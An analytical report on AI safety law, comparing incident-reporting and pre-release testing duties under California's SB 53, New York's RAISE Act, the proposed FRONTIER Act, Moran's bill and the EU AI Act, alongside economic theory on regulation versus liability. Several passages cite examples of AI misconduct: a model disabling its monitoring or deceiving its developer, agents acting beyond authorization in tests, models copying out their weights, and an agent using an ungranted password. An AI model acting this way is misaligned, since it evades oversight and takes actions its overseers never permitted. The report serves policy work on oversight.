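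Precise rules can have loopholes too. Some states exempted encrypted data from their laws on reporting data breaches, and companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole, according to research by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite. AI laws probably need a quick way to revise the definition of a reportable incident. Moran's bill lets Commerce add reportable events by regulation, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53.

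### When the clock starts

California's reporting period starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, but the act does not define discovery. New York's starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Moran's bill similarly relies on what a developer "knows, or reasonably believes".

Suppose that on March 1 an engineer finds logs strongly suggesting that a model disabled its monitoring, and the company confirms on March 20 that this was reportable deception. If the logs were enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the New York report is due on March 4 and the report under Moran's bill on March 8. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on March 20, which would give it until April 4. A court might instead count from March 1, which would make the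 deadline March 16.

California's wording therefore gives companies a reason to investigate slowly, while New York's may lead them to file reports that turn out to be wrong. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest a sensible compromise in which the company gives a quick first notice and adds details as it learns more. All three texts allow this, but only Moran's bill requires the updates. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the EU's deadlines range from 2 to 15 days depending on the type of harm.

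These reporting deadlines don't start until someone notices the incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish and follow a plan for identifying critical safety incidents, but they set no minimum standard for monitoring. A company with poor monitoring could comply with the reporting duty simply because it didn't know about incidents it would otherwise have to report.

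A bipartisan House bill on emergency shutdowns would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and to preserve the model's weights and operating records (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*). The reporting provisions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require companies to preserve this evidence, which can disappear before investigators see it.

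### Reporting a dangerous capability before release

Moran's bill would also require developers to report some discoveries even when nothing has gone wrong. A developer would have to tell Commerce if a covered model could materially help with cyberattacks on important systems or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It would also have to report a model that showed, without prompting, that it could substantially speed up or automate AI research, if the developer believed this could have serious implications for security.

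These provisions can apply before release. The bill exempts some behavior that appears only in tests designed to provoke it, but this exemption covers attempts to evade human control, not dangerous capabilities. If a company's own testers found that an unreleased model could break into industrial systems, the company would have seven days to report it. (This assumes that Commerce had defined covered models by their abilities. If it listed them by name, a new model might not be covered in time.)

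This would work partly like a testing mandate, since officials could learn about a dangerous model before its release. But they would learn only what the developer had found, without examining the model themselves. The developer could also release the model before the seven days were up, and the bill would not let Commerce stop the release.

The bill has two further weaknesses. First, it does not require developers to test for these capabilities, so a company that tested less would have less to report. The ban on using reports against developers reduces the incentive to test less but does not remove it, because a report could still bring unwelcome attention. Second, reports could become routine. Schwab and colleagues already count offensive cyber capability among the risks of current general-purpose models. If every new frontier model qualified, a report would show little more than that a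 new model existed.

Tests can also cause incidents. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorized action against real systems and people during capability tests, according to Schwab and colleagues. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. SB 53 would require a report of such an event only if it caused the specified harm or involved dangerous deception of the developer. Moran's bill would probably cover more of them, because a test of hacking ability is not designed to make a model exceed its authority.

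### What researchers propose

Researchers broadly support incident reporting but disagree about how much should be reported. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends that developers at first be required to report only clearly defined, severe events, such as major security breaches or malicious behavior by a model. Users and other companies could report lesser problems voluntarily. The paper reviews 21 studies of American reporting systems and compares the design of 11 systems. It concludes that broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with low-priority reports, and that officials can widen the requirement once they can handle more reports.

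A 2025 proposal for mandatory reporting from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, counts near misses as incidents, according to Sidhu and colleagues. A standard report would cover the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organizations affected, and the surrounding context. California's form does not specifically require technical data or information about victims.

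Wei and Heim also want to collect information widely, but through several channels. Severe harm is rare, and knowledge of AI problems is spread among developers, the businesses that use their models, and the public. They would consider separate systems for learning and for accountability, run by different agencies. In their case studies, people tended to trust an agency more with reports of their mistakes if it could not punish them.

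A narrow compulsory duty can exist alongside broad voluntary reporting, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. The main dispute is whether companies should be free to keep near misses to themselves. Gailmard and colleagues have the stronger case for the first years of a new office with few staff. For catastrophic risks, however, the most useful reports would come too late under a rule limited to actual disasters. Moran's near-miss clause is a reasonable compromise, although the bill's other triggers are much broader than Gailmard and colleagues would advise.

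The state laws partly follow the mixed model by letting the public report critical safety incidents. Officials must review developers' reports, but they can choose whether to review the public's reports. Neither state invites users to report less serious problems, so the laws leave out much of the mixed model's voluntary reporting.

Even complete reports would be hard to interpret without knowing how much people use each model. Ten incidents among a million users suggest a rate 1,000 times higher than ten among a billion. None of the three American texts expressly requires usage figures, and Gailmard and colleagues identify this as an unsolved problem. They also favor public access to anonymized data so that outsiders can find patterns. But because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a state might have to remove so much detail to protect their identities that its yearly summary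 would be of little use.

Sidhu and colleagues raise the more basic question of what counts as one incident. If the same fault harms people in a thousand separate businesses, a developer could count one incident or a thousand. The choice affects whether the case reaches a legal threshold and whether two companies' numbers are comparable. Sidhu and colleagues propose common monitoring guidelines and a reporting template, but they leave open whether legislators should adopt one definition everywhere.

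### Reporting rules outside the United States

Schwab and colleagues surveyed the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own, using data from July 30, 2026. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and serious incident reporting. But almost none of these provisions placed a binding duty on the company that builds the model.

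Existing reporting rules often come from older systems of regulation and apply to organizations that use AI. For example, a hospital might have to report a failure to its health regulator, while the company that built the underlying model has no duty to tell anyone. Only 22 percent of all the provisions surveyed were in binding law.

These governments also have less leverage than California because the companies that build frontier models are based elsewhere. Even so, Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for AI providers.

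## Designs that combine testing, audits and reporting

Some laws and bills combine duties to test, audit and report, so that officials do not have to rely on only one. The most detailed are the FRONTIER Act, which is pending in Congress, and the EU AI Act, which is in force. Both require developers to report incidents and disclose how they assessed their models, but neither requires them to wait for a government test before release.

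### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on June 4, 2026. Besides catastrophic risk, the draft covered matters such as teacher training and research funding, and a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The sponsors therefore split it up and introduced the rules on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act on July 23.

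The draft's duties would have applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The bill instead has three tiers, and a company in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the lower ones. Placement in the upper two tiers depends on a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

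| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Published frontier AI framework, annual audit, registration, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
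| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), with a report at least every six months |

The bill sets obligations according to computing power, revenue and spending, although Saxena described it as setting them according to what a system can do. A developer enters an upper tier only if both its revenue and its spending are high enough. A laboratory that had spent $15 billion on AI but earned only $40 million over three years would stay in the lowest tier and would not need a safety framework or an audit, however dangerous its model was.

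A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better training methods made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

### What the FRONTIER Act requires before release

Under the U.S. House text, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers the model's intended uses, any assessments of catastrophic risk under the developer's framework, the results of those assessments, and the role of outside evaluators. A developer can remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from the public version, but it must explain the cuts and send the under secretary a full copy.

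The bill doesn't require the government to test the model or read the report before release, so a developer could publish the report and open the model to customers at the same time. A developer that supplies a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons may also postpone publishing the report, provided the under secretary has it by the time the model is supplied.

The bill addresses testing mainly through the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer must explain how it sets risk thresholds, checks whether each model could cross them, uses outside evaluators and decides whether to release the model or use it internally. The developer must follow its framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The under secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write minimum requirements for these frameworks. Strict requirements could make developers' own tests demanding,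 but weak ones would let each company set its own standard.

Developers in the lowest tier don't need a framework. Since the transparency report covers only risk assessments made under a framework, their reports might contain no risk assessments.

### Audits and independent verification

Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor checks each year whether a large developer followed its own framework. Suppose a company commits in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that gives "decisive" help. The auditor would look for the test records and check that the release decision matched them, but would not have to assess whether "decisive" was too high a bar.

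According to Tam's *United States*, Illinois's SB 315 requires this kind of review every year from 2028. An annual audit can catch a company that skips its promised tests, but perhaps not until long after release. If a company released a model in February, a month after its last audit, the next auditor might not examine the decision to release it until the following January.

The IVO has a broader job than the auditor because it must judge whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking both probability and magnitude into account.

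This standard could allow a lot of risk. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss would be $100 million. A model with $10 billion in expected benefits would pass easily by that arithmetic, even if the benefits went to its customers and the losses fell on other people. The bill does not prescribe a method for comparing benefits with losses or for valuing deaths. Each IVO would propose its own methods when it applied for a license, so two IVOs could reach different conclusions about the same model.

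An assessment would then lead to a series of replies:

- The IVO sends its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time.
- Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or plans to do about the recommended fixes.
- Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the under secretary a summary that includes this opinion. It must also publish a redacted copy of the IVO's report.

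If new information or a new capability later makes the IVO's conclusions wrong, the IVO has seven days to file a supplemental report. The IVO also examines risks from internal use, so it could discover a dangerous model before release. But the bill does not require an assessment of each new model before it goes on sale, so a developer could release one between six-monthly reports.

A developer that disagreed with the IVO could apparently explain that it planned to do nothing. The bill penalizes a failure to respond but sets no specific penalty for rejecting a recommended fix. Commerce's regulations on IVOs must cover when corrective action is mandatory, which might close this gap. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill but asked for government tools to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

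Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, raised the same problem with outside testing in general, saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The criticism fits the ordinary IVO process because the act's strongest tool is available only in an emergency.

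IVOs would also have mixed incentives. Developers would choose their own IVOs, so an IVO could win business by being lenient. Victims of a disaster could sue an IVO only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The main deterrent is that Commerce must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified prove inadequately protected, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This threat may be weak for rare catastrophes, because an IVO could approve poor safeguards for years before anything went wrong.

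Very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO after Commerce licensed the first one able to take a client. If no suitable organization applied for a license, the hiring requirement would never take effect.

### Incident reports and their consequences

The FRONTIER Act's list of critical safety incidents resembles California's, but it drops the requirement of injury in two places. The text covers:

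- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their unauthorized modification or removal
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model
- a model's deception of its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, on the same terms as in California

The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, leaves out unauthorized modification of the weights. This omission matters because someone could tamper with a model without copying it. Read literally, the bill's text also covers an employee who opens the weights without permission, even if the file never leaves the company.

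"Loss of control" is harder to apply because the bill does not define it, and a definition is not among the regulations the bill requires Commerce to write. Two companies could therefore classify the same event differently. A developer would probably report a model that copied itself to an outside computer, but might not report an AI agent that used a password nobody had given it, then stopped when an engineer noticed.

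In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the bill, wanted new language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A containment rule that specified which boundaries a model must not cross could give developers a clearer trigger than loss of control.

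A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to the under secretary once it knew enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Because the bill words the 24-hour rule as an exception to the 72-hour rule, a developer could argue that it did not have to tell the under secretary in the most urgent cases. Congress could fix this by requiring both reports.

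The under secretary must review every report from a developer, but the bill requires nothing further, such as an investigation, a reply or a warning to other developers. After an incident, the under secretary may order a new assessment of a very large developer, but not of a smaller one. State attorneys general who have opted in may receive the reports.

If an IVO decides that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary then decides whether to issue an emergency order.

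The two channels are only loosely connected. No provision requires the developer or the under secretary to send incident reports to the IVO, although the IVO can ask the developer for its records. An IVO that knew about a theft might conclude its last assessment was out of date, but if nobody told it, it might not find out until its next round of questions. A duty to copy the IVO on every incident report would be a small change with a clear benefit.

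### Emergency orders from Commerce

Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It could therefore block a release, but only if it already had evidence of danger. That evidence might come from an IVO, an incident report or the summaries of internal risk that large developers must send, normally at least every three months.

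The legal standard is looser than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. A secretary could argue that such a risk was "present" years before any attack was likely. A court might require more urgency, because "imminent" would otherwise add almost nothing to the definition.

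The secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. Before that, the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding that set out the facts. It would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with a new finding each time.

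Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on June 1 and the developer asks for a hearing on June 11, the last day allowed. The secretary has until July 11 to decide the case, and the provisional order expires on July 16. That leaves five days to issue a final order, which could last until October 14 without renewal.

Courts generally could not review the provisional order until a final one replaced it. A developer might therefore lose six weeks of sales because of a preliminary judgment, a heavy loss if that judgment is wrong. But an emergency power that had to wait for a trial would be of little use. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

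The act would also stop other federal officials, including the president, from using any other power, such as export controls, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It would not prevent them from using those powers for a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign government.

### Whistleblowers, state laws and the November revisions

A reporting system fails when a company hides an incident and no one else reveals it. The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included whistleblower protections, but the FRONTIER Act has none. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

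That criticism is right about violations of the act in general but slightly too broad for incidents. Members of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the under secretary, and presumably employees could too. But the under secretary would not have to review their reports, and the bill would not stop a company from firing an employee it suspected of reporting.

The bill as introduced would have replaced much of the state system by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, which suggests that the bar would cover existing laws despite the word "new".

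The ban on state rules has no delayed start, but Commerce would have 180 days to set up the federal reporting channel. Until it does, developers might have no enforceable duty to report to the states and no federal channel to use. The duty to have an audit would begin a year after enactment.

A court ruling could open a more lasting gap. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that nothing in the bill ties the ban on state laws to the new federal duties, so if a court struck down the federal transparency rules, states might still be unable to enforce their own. The post suggests a one-sentence fix. The June draft's limits on state law would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, but the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date.

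Trahan changed course on November 19 with a new section-by-section outline. It would let states keep laws more protective than the federal act, known as *floor preemption*, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan had not released the full text by November 29. Citing Politico, Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require developers to disclose work on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI largely without people, and to undergo audits of it. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

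Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. The more protective law would not always be obvious. A state might require reports within 48 hours but only after someone was hurt, while the federal act allowed 72 hours but also covered thefts with no victims. Congress could let states keep any stricter provision, but developers would then have to follow the strictest parts of several laws.

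If H.R. 9925 does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse, and Trahan would have to introduce the revised version as a new bill.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on companies that provide models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice can be due well before release.

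Article 55 of the act sets out the main duties. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must also reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. No official has to approve the evaluation results before release.

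These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments, mainly to postpone separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. The proposal did not remove the evaluation and reporting duties in Article 55.

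The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives these broad duties more detail. Companies can choose to sign the Code and then use it to show that they comply with the act. A company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must show compliance another way.

Under the Code, a company sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and evaluations by the time of release. In some cases, it can send the report up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim report. The company must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. This requirement goes further than the FRONTIER Act, which does not tie outside evaluations to particular releases.

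The Code replaces "without undue delay" with four deadlines for a first report:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of rules that protect fundamental rights.

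These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. The deadline is longer for a death than for a theft, perhaps because it can take time to work out whether a model contributed. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks while the problem continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property and the environment, but does not list theft of model weights. A company that had not signed the Code could therefore argue that a theft was not reportable until it led to harm. The AI Office might disagree, but the Code gives it a much clearer rule to apply.

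Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the act's panel of scientific experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to help.

If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

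As in the FRONTIER Act, an incident report does not automatically lead to an evaluation. The Commission can choose to examine the model itself, while the American under secretary would normally order an assessment from a private IVO.

### One stolen model under seven texts

Suppose a developer releases a frontier model in the United States and the EU on March 1, 2027. The developer has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI over the previous three years, so it is in the FRONTIER Act's highest tier. On April 10, 40 days after release, the developer learns that someone has stolen the model's weights. The theft has not hurt anyone, and there is no sign of an imminent attack.

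The table is also based on four assumptions: the pending American bills have become law as introduced, their start-up periods are over, the state laws remain in force, and the developer has signed the EU's Code.

| Text | Required before release | First report on the theft |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A published safety framework and a transparency report by the release date; no government test | None without an injury; April 25 if the developer already knew of one on April 10 |
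| RAISE Act | A published safety plan; no government test | None without an injury; April 13 if the developer already knew of one on April 10 |
| FRONTIER Act | A published framework and a transparency report by the release date; no government test | April 13 |
| Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act | No test; a report within seven days of discovering certain dangerous capabilities | April 17 at the latest |
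| S. 2938 | Participation in the Energy Department's testing program | None |
| Warner's Secure AI Development Act | Access for the National Security Agency by February 8 | None; reporting is voluntary |
| EU AI Act and Code | Notice to the Commission, the developer's own evaluation, and a report to the AI Office by the release date | April 15 |

The two state laws in the table count a theft only once it injures or kills someone, so even their 24-hour rules would require no report if the thieves were preparing an attack. Given the same evidence of an imminent attack, the FRONTIER Act would require a call to law enforcement by April 11. SB 315 requires an annual audit, but the theft would not trigger one.

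After the report on April 13, the under secretary could order an IVO to check the developer's security. The Commerce secretary could order restrictions on the model if the theft created an imminent catastrophic risk. Those restrictions would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with it, but the thieves would still have their copy. The restrictions could still prevent a second theft or stop the developer from building a successor on the same insecure computers.

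In Europe, the developer would have to send an update by May 13 if the incident remained unresolved. The Code does not make clear when the theft of a file that anyone can copy counts as resolved. A company might say the incident was resolved once it had removed the intruders from its network, while officials might want updates for as long as the stolen model was in use.

The dates in the table would be the same if the thieves had copied the weights on March 6, so a developer that noticed the theft late would still meet every deadline. However, the FRONTIER Act requires the developer's framework to cover cybersecurity and incident detection. The annual auditor could check whether the developer had done the monitoring it promised, and the IVO could judge whether that monitoring was good enough.

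## What regulatory theory says about acting before or after harm

Economists were comparing rules that apply before harm with rules that apply after it long before anyone proposed AI laws. They usually compare safety regulation, which requires firms to take certain precautions, with liability, which makes firms pay for the harm they cause. A testing mandate is fairly close to safety regulation, but the theory applies less directly to an incident reporting duty because such a duty is not liability.

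### Four factors in choosing between regulation and liability

The legal economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published in a journal the following year, identified four factors that determine which approach works better:

- whether the firm or the government knows more about the risk
- whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do
- whether the firm would face a lawsuit
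- how much each system costs to run

Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation.

A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), expresses the problems of payment and lawsuits as a formula. Let *x* be what a firm spends on precautions, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm an accident would do. Society wants the firm to minimize *x + p(x) × h*. A firm that faces only liability will instead minimize

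*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

where *q* is the probability that victims sue and *y* is the value of the firm's assets. The firm ignores any harm beyond its assets and discounts the rest by its chance of escaping a lawsuit.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a $50 billion loss, and victims would sue half the time. The expected loss to society is $500 million, but the developer, which can lose no more than its assets, expects to pay only $50 million. It would therefore reject many precautions whose benefit to society exceeds their cost. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that courts could make up for missing lawsuits by setting damages equal to the harm divided by the probability of a lawsuit, but raising damages beyond what the firm owns has no further effect.

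The richest AI companies could pay $50 billion, but smaller developers could not. No payment fully compensates people who die, and *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that liability alone can therefore be inefficient even when the firm has plenty of money. Governments could also require insurance, since firms have little reason to insure voluntarily against judgments they could never pay. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), studies of environmental damage found strong evidence that firms unable to pay for harm take too little care, and that compulsory insurance can help.

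Lawsuits over harm from AI are also less likely when victims can't trace the harm to a model. A hospital that loses its records to hackers may never learn which AI model the hackers used, or whether they used one at all.

Liability has a stronger case when it comes to knowledge of the risk, because a developer usually understands its own model better than officials do. In Shavell's model, a regulator who cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them, so the safer firms spend too much on precautions and the most dangerous spend too little. A fixed 21-day access period for every frontier model could have the same flaw. But officials sometimes know things that developers don't, such as which weapons a terrorist group is trying to build. In an extension of Shavell's model, regulation can then correct for firms that underestimate the danger.

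Administrative cost also tends to favor liability, since lawsuits happen only after harm while tests happen before every release. The expense of lawsuits reduces this advantage. Estimates cited by Shavell put legal and other costs at a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* recommends lawsuits for very unlikely events, because they may be cheaper to administer, and regulation for companies too poor to pay for the harm they cause. An AI catastrophe could be both very unlikely and too expensive for the developer to pay for. In that case, ability to pay should probably count for more, because victims could recover little from a bankrupt company even if lawsuits were cheap to administer.

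### Using both kinds of rule

Many economists treated regulation and liability as substitutes and concluded that a government should pick the cheaper one. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) showed that the two can work better together. The argument depends on the difficulty of predicting how much care a court will require under *negligence*, the legal rule that a firm pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. It does not require that firms go bankrupt or that victims fail to sue.

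If a developer is fairly sure that a court would expect about 100 hours of testing for weapons risks, it will probably do slightly more than 100, because going from 95 hours to 105 would almost eliminate its chance of having to pay damages. If the court might instead expect anything from 0 to 200 hours, with every figure equally likely, ten more hours would reduce that chance by only five percentage points, and the developer may do much less than 100. The 1987 working paper by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen gives genetic engineering as an example of a new technology with this much uncertainty, and AI is at least as new to the courts.

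Regulation can help by ruling out the most lenient standards a court might apply. If the law requires at least 60 hours of testing, the developer knows that a court will expect between 60 and 200. The probability that a court finds 100 hours inadequate rises from 50 percent to 71 percent, which gives the developer a reason to exceed the legal minimum. The minimum should therefore be lower than the ideal level of care, because liability will push firms above it. Shavell reached the same conclusion by considering that firms may be unable to pay for the harm they cause or may never be sued. In that model, however, combining regulation with liability has no advantage if liability is too weak to push any firm above the minimum.

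This is a good argument for a modest testing requirement backed by liability, but a minimum requirement makes matters worse if firms are already too cautious. The proof was also incomplete until Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) added what they call a mild premise. For a harm that is new, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic, Kolstad and colleagues suggest that regulation might have to be used without liability, since a lawsuit might have no chance of success.

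*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models AI developers who are more optimistic about their products than the rest of society. A developer that believes the chance of a $50 billion disaster is 0.1 percent expects to pay only $50 million, even if it could pay in full and would certainly be sued. Charging developers in advance for expected harm does not solve the problem either, because the correct charge would depend on what each developer believes, and developers could misstate their beliefs to pay less.

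Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage process. When the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator first limits the release to a small group of users, then uses what it learns to decide whether to allow a full release or order a withdrawal. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary version of the first stage. The proposal supports giving regulators the power to hold back models, but they would learn about the risks from real use rather than from tests in a government laboratory, so they would still need someone to report what happened.

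The result also depends on measuring social welfare using the regulator's beliefs. If officials were too pessimistic and developers were right, the same process would delay useful products with no benefit.

Economists disagree about whether society learns about AI's risks by waiting or by using it. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about disaster risk as time passes, which favors delay, while Gans assumes that people learn by using AI, which can favor faster release if it can be undone. But if a release is irreversible, as when a company publishes a model's weights, learning from use comes too late. In that case, the best policy in Guerreiro and colleagues' model is to allow only releases whose expected benefits already exceed their expected harms.

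### What a reporting duty adds

A reporting duty provides information that both regulation and liability depend on, but it does not set a safety standard for models or require developers to pay anyone. Officials can use reports to decide which dangers a test should cover. Courts could use them to judge what precautions are reasonable, and victims could use them to find out whom to sue, which would raise *q* in Shavell's formula.

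Incident reports are especially useful for dangers that nobody thought to test for. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated checks before release cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system. Bommasani and colleagues also value reporting because it shows regulators both actual harm and unexpected sources of risk.

However, the confidentiality rules in the state laws and Moran's bill do little to help victims sue, even if they encourage candor.

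Some testing mandates also mainly provide information. S. 2938 and Warner's frontier testing bill have no pass mark, so they would not set the minimum standard that Kolstad and colleagues had in mind.

### A worked example

Suppose again that a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $50 billion loss. A test catches 60 percent of such cases, and someone then prevents the loss. The expected loss without the test is $500 million, so the test's expected benefit is 60 percent of that, or $300 million. If testing and delay cost $310 million, the mandate loses $10 million on average.

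Small changes to the assumptions can reverse this result.

| Assumption changed | Expected benefit | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | $310 million | −$10 million |
| The test catches 70 percent of dangerous models | $350 million | $310 million | +$40 million |
| The chance of disaster is 2 percent | $600 million | $310 million | +$290 million |
| The chance of disaster is 0.5 percent | $150 million | $310 million | −$160 million |
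| Developers ignore half of the correct warnings | $150 million | $310 million | −$160 million |
| The test wrongly flags 5 percent of safe models, at $400 million each | $300 million | $330 million | −$30 million |

The chance of disaster matters most because it is the hardest number to estimate. Experts who put it at 0.5 percent and 2 percent would reach opposite conclusions about the mandate, and no record of past AI catastrophes exists to settle the matter. (Real detection rates and costs are uncertain too.)

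A test can be worth acting on even when most of its warnings are wrong. Among 10,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous. The test would flag 60 of those and 495 safe ones, so about eight in nine warnings would be wrong. But each flagged model would have an 11 percent chance of causing the disaster, an expected loss of $5.4 billion, so spending $400 million to hold it back and investigate would be well worth it. A model that passed would still have a 0.4 percent chance of causing the disaster, so its developer would have good reason to keep monitoring it.

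These calculations also assume that a 1 percent chance of losing $50 billion is no worse than a certain loss of $500 million. People who buy insurance typically pay more than their expected losses to protect themselves against a ruinous one. If the public would pay $520 million to remove this risk, the test's benefit would rise to $312 million, just enough to justify its cost.

Suppose that a different fault would cause twenty incidents of $20 million each, or $400 million in total, if none were reported. The developer reports the first one, and the resulting warning prevents half of the remaining $380 million in harm, saving $190 million. If reporting and responding cost $10 million, the reporting duty has a net benefit of $180 million.

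This result depends on the harm being repeated and on someone noticing it early. If the developer recognized the problem only at the tenth incident, a report would prevent half of the remaining ten and save $100 million. If there were only three incidents in total, it would save $20 million. Reporting also produces false alarms. A thousand trivial reports, at $50,000 each to write and review, would cost $50 million and might keep officials from noticing an important one.

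A report does much less against a single irreversible disaster. If the first incident is the $50 billion loss, there are not nineteen more to prevent. The report might help stop another developer from repeating the mistake, or limit the damage if the disaster unfolds slowly. Otherwise, reporting helps only if a warning sign comes first. Suppose one disaster in five follows a near miss that the developer must report, and officials prevent half of those disasters. The expected saving is then $50 million, a sixth of what the test saves. The saving could be zero under a law that requires reports only after an injury.

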